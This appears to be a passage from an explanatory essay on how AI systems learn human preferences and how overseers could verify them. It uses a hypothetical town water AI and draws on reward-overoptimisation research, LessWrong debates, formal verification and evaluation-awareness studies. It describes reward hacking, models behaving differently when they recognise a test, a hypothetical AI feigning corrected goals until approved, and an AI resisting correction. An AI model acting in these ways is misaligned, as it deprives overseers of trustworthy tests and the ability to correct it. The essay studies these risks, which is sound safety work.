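Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of its judgements. They then froze each proxy, optimised a language model to give answers that the proxy scored highly, and scored those answers with the gold model.

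They did the pushing in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. If *R* is the gold score and the starting model scores 0, the results fit these formulas:

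*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy's size and training data, and their values differ for each method. For best-of-*n* sampling, *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Suppose the water AI drafts plans for the council and a frozen reward model picks one, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25. With 6 drafts, *d* is about 0.98 and the true score of the chosen plan is about 0.98 × (1 − 0.245) = 0.74. With 150 drafts, *d* is about 2 and the true score peaks at 1.00. With 60,000 drafts, *d* is about 3.16 and the true score drops to 0.66. The council would get a worse plan from 60,000 drafts than from 6, even though the reward model would score it higher. The values of *α* and *β* are invented, but Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-*n* sampling from results with no more than 1,000 answers,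 then tested it up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread, half of every gain in the proxy's score would also appear in the gold score, which would keep rising. The proxies may also badly misjudge unusual answers. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping earlier.

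That experiment used versions of GPT-3, with another reward model standing in for the humans. Later work has found the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model was trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on separate test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, it wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon.

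Designers could try to prevent this by storing more judgements before launch. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on what this can achieve in a simplified model. With *M* stored comparisons, the true improvement over the starting model can't exceed

*σ* √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *σ* is the spread in the true quality of answers, *K* is the KL divergence that the designers allow, and *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. Even if every answer were relevant to every question and *K* were unlimited, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling only from about 3.8*σ* to 5.2*σ*. In experiments over that range, with a large reward model again standing in for people, the improvement grew about as slowly as the theory predicts.

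The proof assumes that the designers choose the comparisons without knowing which questions will come up or how good the answers are. This is nearly true of designers who fill an archive before launch. The proof doesn't cover an AI that asks people about the particular plans it is considering, a case Aouad and colleagues leave for later work.

### New answers and new judgements

Developers use the word "online" for two kinds of training, which differ in whether the model of human preferences stays fixed or is updated during training. In the more common kind, the language model produces new answers as it trains, but a reward model built from earlier judgements scores them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes standard RLHF this way.

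In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) wanted a video game agent to run to a particular one of three launch pads. They ranked recordings of its play by a simple rule that stood in for human judgement, and trained a reward model on the rankings. The agent then played 9,600 more rounds, learning from the reward model's scores. Its behaviour in those rounds was new, but the reward model scored it using only the preferences in the earlier rankings.

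In the other kind of online training, people judge the new answers too, and developers update the reward model to match. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows why this could matter, using the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If a chatbot trained on those scores starts to apologise constantly, the old reward model will keep giving it high scores, however many new answers it scores. A person would soon object. The paper instead proposes adapting the reward model during training using the chatbot's internal states, which look different when the chatbot is exploiting the reward model. This helps the reward model keep up with changes in the chatbot, but those states aren't new evidence about what people want.

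The case for fresh human judgements is plausible, but these experiments support it only indirectly. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. But they added more comparisons of the same kind and didn't collect judgements on the strange answers that the optimised model had begun to produce. The statistical model that learned from other people's answers to a new question also supports asking again, but nobody was optimising against it.

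Fresh judgements also carry the judges' own mistakes, such as a liking for flattery.

### What stays fixed while a chatbot is in use

Commercial chatbots mix stored and updated preferences. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both companies use these documents in training and revise them from time to time. The constitution mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of a business that builds on the model, then the user's.

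| Part of the system | What it contributes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Information about people from text, and habits from later training | When developers release a new version |
| Reward models | Scores that shape the weights during training | When developers retrain them, usually before a release |
| Written principles | The company's account of good behaviour | When the company revises them, with most of the effect coming after retraining |
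| Instructions and conversation | What this business or user wants now | With every message |

The chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If Ruth tells it that her pipe must run beside the river, it can follow that requirement for the rest of the conversation because her message is part of the text it works from. The next conversation starts without her message unless the product saves notes.

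Within a conversation, a chatbot resembles the design with a fixed definition and open evidence. The written principles act as a rough definition, and the user supplies evidence about what she wants. Over several releases, it looks more like the design in which both stay open, except that the company's staff, rather than the AI, revise the definition. A model may be able to quote a written principle and still break it, because the principle affects its behaviour only as far as training and instructions have made it do so.

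Retraining is a slow form of learning from people, and the developers make a decision at each step. Suppose the residents turn against a dam in March and the next version of the model comes out in September. Until September, the model can take the change into account only if someone mentions it in the conversation or the product lets the model look up recent news.

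## What can be verified under each design

Developers test each new version of a chatbot before releasing it, and if the tests miss something they can usually withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A town that hands its water to a powerful AI may get no second chance. The residents would want good reasons beforehand to believe that the AI will act on their reflective preferences, which means finding support for three separate claims:

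- The definition picks out reflective preferences, and not something nearby such as survey answers.
- The AI's estimate of those preferences is right in the situations where it acts.
- The AI acts on that estimate.

Each claim can fail in the lead pipes example. If the designers defined the residents' preferences as whatever they vote for, an AI that works perfectly will keep the pipes. If the definition is sound but the AI underestimates how much people object to being slowly poisoned, it will also keep them. If training has left the AI trying to minimise complaints, it may know exactly what the residents would want and still keep the pipes and say nothing about the lead. The pipes stay in all three cases, so the residents can't tell from the result which claim has failed.

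### What inspectors can check, and when

Suppose the town appoints inspectors. What they can check depends on how much the designers have left open.

| | Fixed model | Fixed definition, evidence at run time | Open-ended learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the definition right? | By argument before launch, since inspectors need a standard for judging the model | By argument before launch | Before launch, only for the first definition and the rule for revising it |
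| Is the estimate right? | On sample cases before launch, and in new circumstances only later | Before launch, only for the learning method and early estimates | The same, but the definition may have changed by the time anyone checks |
| Does the AI act on it? | By tests and partial proofs before launch, then from its record | The same, but for every estimate it might reach | The same, but for every definition and estimate it might reach |
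| Which errors about preferences can the AI correct itself? | None | Errors in the estimate | Errors in the estimate and the definition, unless the revising rule is at fault |

If the AI carries a fixed model of the residents' preferences, the inspectors can examine all of it while the AI is still powerless, and the AI will use the same model afterwards. For example, they can check how it ranks a full river against cheap water and know that the ranking will be the same in twenty years. However, any mistake they miss will also remain in the model.

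An AI that learns at run time can recover from some of the mistakes that inspectors miss, though inspectors can verify less of it at launch. They can test its learning method on old records from other towns and see whether it predicts what those residents said later, but they can't examine an estimate that the AI won't form for ten years. If its learning is open-ended, the AI might also reason its way from a sound definition to a bad one, so a careful inspection at launch is weak evidence about its goal a decade later.

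If the council kept the power to rewrite the AI's goals, it could in principle correct any error under any of the designs, provided that somebody noticed the error and the AI let the council act.

### A software tester's objection

The 2010 forum dispute was about how anyone could check the AI's estimate. Perplexed, a LessWrong commenter who had worked in software testing, suggested training an AI to work out its designers' ideals, as developers train a program to read handwriting. The AI would also learn to ask when a case was unclear. Vladimir Nesov pointed him to *Mirrors and Paintings* and replied that if designers need to answer the AI's questions, they are doing something wrong and it won't work.

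Perplexed was skeptical, and asked how he could ever become convinced that an AI had learned more about his wishes from a brain scan than he knew by introspection. Suppose the AI tells him that he really wants to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denies it. His denial might mean that the AI knows him better than he knows himself, or that the AI has a bug. He thought designers would have to ask people questions for at least the first ten thousand scans, and that nobody would trust values extrapolated from scans without decades of evidence that scanning works better than introspection.

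Nesov answered that agreement with people can't be the standard of correctness, because the AI has to give predictably better answers even where it and the person disagree, and some of the questions it must settle can't be put to a human at all. He argued that designers should make the AI correct on strong theoretical grounds and use tests only to check the theory's assumptions, where they expect a test to be possible.

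Perplexed then worked out a version of this that he thought was a pretty good argument. The designers would write a program that is a good scientist, without programming in any neuroscience. It would be simple enough for them to specify its behaviour exactly and prove that it meets the specification. The program would design its own brain scanner and run experiments on people, and the designers would only need to spot-check its findings. Nesov said this was much closer to what he meant, but that "scientist" was probably a bad word for it. He also said he had no idea what kind of system could play the role.

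Nesov was right that tests alone aren't enough, because the AI will face situations nobody thought to test. But the proof in Perplexed's version is about the AI's scientific method, which can't by itself establish what people prefer. An AI that was a perfect scientist could predict everything Tom will do on the stairs and still not know whether he likes them, because the same behaviour fits opposite preferences equally well. The designers would have to tell the AI which of Tom's reactions count as mistakes, and the proof would not show that they had told it correctly.

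### What a disagreement shows

Some arithmetic makes the tester's worry more exact. Suppose Ruth and the water AI both answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what she would want on reflection. The AI errs 2% of the time, Ruth's introspection errs 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

- The AI is right and Ruth is wrong on 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.10 = 98 questions.
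- The AI is wrong and Ruth is right on 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 18 questions.

The AI is therefore wrong in 18 of the 116 disagreements, or about 16%. Ruth would do well to defer to the AI most of the time, even when its answer surprises her.

But the 2% is what the test was meant to establish. The inspectors can't observe it. They can only count the disagreements, and 116 disagreements in 1,000 questions fit many combinations of error rates. If *d* is the rate of disagreement and *h* is Ruth's error rate, the AI's error rate is

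*a* = (*d* − *h*) / (1 − 2*h*).

| Ruth's error rate | The AI's error rate | Share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 60% |
| 2% | 10% | 84% |

The same 116 disagreements could mean that Ruth should usually trust the AI or usually overrule it, depending on how well she knows herself. To measure her self-knowledge, the inspectors would need a record of her reflective preferences, which nobody has.

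The AI's errors are also probably not independent of Ruth's. If the AI learned about Ruth mainly from what she told it, it will tend to repeat her mistakes, so the two will agree on many questions that both get wrong. Before anyone discovers the lead in the pipes, Ruth and the AI might both answer that she would want to keep them.

The inspectors can do better with questions that a little information settles. They could record the AI's prediction of what Ruth will say once a chemist has explained the lead to her, and then have the chemist explain it. This would measure error rates for both designs on questions of that kind. Nesov's approach allows this kind of test. Applying the same error rates to the dam would require a further assumption, because Ruth's view of it may depend on the order in which she hears the arguments.

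### Whether a formal procedure is right by definition

In a later dispute on LessWrong, one commenter argued that designers would have less to verify than people feared. The designers would write an algorithm that examines human brains and extrapolates the values of the people sampled. Because the algorithm formally specifies how to find those values, he argued, its output is right by definition for those people.

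Another commenter asked why a formal specification should guarantee that nothing goes wrong. A third guessed that an exact specification may still not be the one people would want, because it might rest on a faulty assumption or include a step that looks justified but is slightly off. This objection seems decisive. The output is defined as whatever the procedure produces. Whether the procedure finds reflective preferences is a separate claim, and calling its result "right" doesn't support it.

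The first commenter then proposed a test in which researchers would run the procedure on volunteers, use the result to predict their decisions on serious moral questions, and keep the predictions hidden. Afterwards they would check whether the volunteers had decided as predicted, or at least endorsed the predicted decision when they saw it. He stressed that this didn't require simulating a whole world, only the AI's proposed actions in several situations.

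His critic imagined that the volunteers would react in different ways. Some would be delighted. Others would have expected more of whatever they hold sacred but would defer to the computer. Some would want one detail changed, some would be appalled, and some would be uninterested. The critic couldn't say whether this would count as a pass. Even if the procedure had found exactly what these people would want after long reflection, he saw no reason to expect them to endorse it now.

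He thought the problem got worse as the procedure improved. People can reflect a little in twenty minutes in a quiet room, and much more in two hundred years. Building more reflection into the target removes more foolish wishes, but it also makes today's people less likely to recognise the result as theirs. And if the machine's judgment is better than theirs, asking them is pointless or even harmful, like letting passengers override a self-driving car that drives better than any of them.

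The defender fairly answered part of this by pointing out that many ideas, such as life extension and marrying for love, are hard to think of but easy to judge once suggested. He proposed treating endorsement like consent to sex, so that only active enthusiasm would count as a yes and acquiescence would be a strong sign of no. He also wanted to repeat the extraction on separate samples and see whether the answers matched. By the end he agreed that people's endorsement of their own extrapolated values was an open problem.

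Repetition would show that the procedure is consistent, but not that it is correct, just as a faulty bathroom scale can read two kilos too heavy every morning. The hidden predictions are a better test because the volunteers might prove them wrong, but they test reflection only over the length of the experiment.

Failures in such a test would be easier to interpret than passes. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers remarked that we can't test an AI for the right values because we don't know what they are, although a negative test might be possible. If nearly every volunteer is still horrified by the AI's plan after a month of patient explanation, the designers have a strong reason to stop, whereas widespread approval shows only that the plan isn't obviously bad.

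### Testing a utility function on simple cases

Another proposal was to test the utility function itself, without volunteers. In a discussion of how to give an AI human values, one researcher suggested using a very powerful mathematical program to compare formally described scenarios and report which of them the function scores higher. For example, the designers might describe two toy towns that are identical except that one has lead in its water. If the function gives the town with lead a higher score, the designers reject the function.

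The researcher acknowledged that this works only for scenarios simple enough to write down formally, so a function could easily pass every test and still favour something monstrous in the real world. But the researcher also argued that a pass is much stronger evidence when there are principled reasons to think the function is correct than when the AI is a collection of methods that happened to work.

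A few toy towns could plausibly confirm a utility function if the designers already had good reason to trust its general form, just as two points are enough to draw a whole graph if a theory guarantees that it is a straight line. If the graph could be any curve, two points reveal almost nothing about the rest. Nobody has such a theory for a large neural network trained on human judgements, and the optimised answers in Gao and colleagues' experiments show how far such a network can go wrong outside familiar cases.

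A more sceptical participant in the same discussion pointed out that designers get no feedback on whether a method for extracting values is wrong. If an AI predicts what Ruth will do tomorrow, designers can check the prediction the next day, but no later event would show them that the values it extracted from her were wrong. The sceptic therefore preferred designs that rely on short-term predictions of people, which designers can keep checking, though someone must still decide how to use the predictions safely.

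### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the inspectors give up on proving anything general and simply watch the AI at work. They draw 3,000 of its decisions at random and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the inspectors can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1%. A water AI that sets valves and prices all day might soon make a million decisions, and up to about 1,000 of them could still be failures. To rule out failure rates above one in a million, the inspectors would need to see about three million decisions without a failure.

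This reasoning covers only cases like those in the sample. If the 3,000 decisions all come from wet years, they are no guide to what the AI will do in a drought. They are also no guide to what it will do once it has learned to do something new, such as persuade the council.

The inspectors must also be able to recognise a failure. If they notice only half of all failures, a clean sample limits the true failure rate to about 0.2%. If they never notice one kind of failure, the sample puts no limit on how often it happens. For example, inspectors who don't know about the lead in the old pipes will mark every decision to keep them as a success.

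A clean record is most useful as evidence about a fixed model, because the AI will keep using the same preferences that produced the 3,000 decisions. If the AI keeps learning, each record partly describes an earlier version of it. The inspectors could take new samples every year, but they would get each sample only after the AI had made the decisions in it.

### What a proof could cover

Proofs can cover cases that no sample contains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan for obtaining them with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can check the proof without trusting the AI or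 whoever built it. The guarantee may also be a probability, such as a less than one in a million chance that the AI breaks the specification.

For the water AI, the specification might require lead at every tap to stay below a legal limit. The world model would describe the pipes, the chemistry and the pumps. A proof would then cover every combination of valve settings and weather that the model allows, including droughts that have never happened.

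Such a proof supports the claim that the AI acts as specified, but not that the specification captures what people would want. Skalse and Abate, who helped write the framework, have also published results on inferred preferences that show how hard it is to capture what people want. A narrow specification avoids much of this difficulty, since nearly everybody wants less lead in their water. But an AI that provably keeps lead out of the water could still ruin the river, so keeping to the lead limit would not be enough to make it Friendly.

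Andrew Dickson (2024) criticized the world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs are about symbols and give strong guarantees about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. For the threats that matter most, he thought nobody had models or measurements of nearly the necessary quality. Proving that a new treatment chemical is harmless would require a model of the human body far beyond current biology. His argument is strong against promises of certainty about the whole world but weaker against the proof about pipes and pumps, because engineers already have good models of those and can add a safety margin.

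*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for checking an AI's actions when nobody knows the correct world model. The method considers many hypotheses about the world and looks for one that is plausible given the evidence and pessimistic about the proposed action. If the action looks too dangerous under that hypothesis, the AI may not take it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this gives an upper limit on the real risk. The check happens at run time, so it can use new evidence, which suits a learning AI. But the true hypothesis must be among those considered, and someone must still define harm.

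A proof about a neural network must also cover its millions or billions of learned numbers. A commenter in the 2010 thread asked whether anyone could prove such a system correct. He could see how to verify the circuit and the learning algorithm, "but the data values?" Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made some progress in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained tiny networks to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower limits on how often the networks succeed. Trying every input gives a complete but very long proof. Shorter proofs required the researchers to understand how the network works, and small unexplained errors in its numbers added up and weakened the guarantee. The task has an exact definition, and the networks were far smaller than a chatbot.

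Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, use a classic theorem of computer science to show that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it is aligned. They add that designers can avoid this problem by building AIs only from parts they have already proved sound. Verification is therefore still possible for some AIs, and the theorem gives designers a reason to choose one of those.

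An AI that learns at run time is harder to verify because a proof has to hold for everything the AI might learn. Designers could instead require a new proof before each update takes effect, whereas a fixed model needs only one proof.

### AIs that recognise a test

In another early LessWrong thread, a commenter predicted that a sufficiently smart AI would act as though its makers' corrections had changed its goals, if it expected them to judge it by its behaviour. After they approved it, it would unexpectedly return to its old goals. A clean sample of 3,000 decisions would then be worthless, because the AI would have treated those decisions differently from the rest.

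Part of this can now be measured. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, versus about 92% for the human comparison group. Models have improved a good deal since then.

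Recognising a test matters for verification only if it changes what a model does, and there is evidence that it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models to follow written rules against covertly breaking instructions or hiding information. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also reasoned more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning made covert actions less common. The fall therefore overstates the improvement by an unknown amount.

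By 2026, models' tendency to notice that they were being tested was limiting what outside testers would conclude. According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research found no flagrant misbehaviour in an early version of the model. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

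These results make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, whether a system has a fixed model of human preferences or keeps learning them. They don't show that the tested models had hidden goals, because a model may notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

Researchers have had some success in making models behave as if nobody were testing them. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add certain labels to its computer code only during tests. They then adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of the test, and it mostly left the labels out, as it would in real use. They could tell that this worked because they had planted the behaviour themselves, whereas inspectors of the water AI wouldn't know what behaviour to look for.

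### Approval, reflection and correction after launch

Observing the AI in real use avoids the need to disguise a test. But a council that reviews the water AI's decisions every month learns only whether it approves of them, given what it knows that month. As the AI takes over more of the town's measurements, the council will increasingly depend on the AI for the facts it uses to judge those decisions.

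Oversight can get closer to reflective preferences than this. The council could choose some residents by lot and have them study a decision for a month with independent chemists and engineers, without contact with the AI, so that it can't influence their answer. The AI would seal its prediction of their conclusion in advance. Other panels could take a day or a year. If the AI predicted all of them well, the town would have some reason to trust its predictions about longer reflection. That reason would be weakest for questions like the dam, where panels might keep splitting.

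The town might decide that it doesn't need proof if it can correct the AI's mistakes as they appear. People manage most institutions this way. Correction worked for the GPT-4o update because the problem showed quickly, the previous version was still available, and the model couldn't resist. A mistake in the water AI's prices could also be corrected, since it would show up in the next bills and the council could refund the money. But if the AI used a chemical that causes harm after thirty years, the town would discover the mistake too late to prevent the harm, even if the AI was willing to stop using it.

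The council also can't assume that the AI will be willing to take correction. An AI that thinks it has learned everything the council could teach it has no further reason to defer, and if its definition is wrong, it will resist the people who could repair it. The council therefore needs some evidence before launch that the AI will accept correction. This is a narrower claim than Friendliness and may be easier to test or prove, but an AI that recognises tests could pass this one too.

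One participant in the early forum debates wanted to build AI in stages, developing what it does together with how it does it, so that it would have many built-in constraints by the time anyone trusted it to act in the outside world. The town could do this by giving the AI the meters first, then the pumps, then prices, and finally the choice of chemicals. At each stage the council would see how the AI handles mistakes that are still easy to reverse, but not how it behaves when it no longer needs the council's permission.

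People can also correct the AI when it is right. Suppose it works out from its own measurements that the pipes leach lead, and starts to dig them up. The residents see closed roads and higher bills, don't believe the measurements, and vote to make it stop. If it obeys, the residents keep drinking lead even though the oversight has worked exactly as its designers intended.
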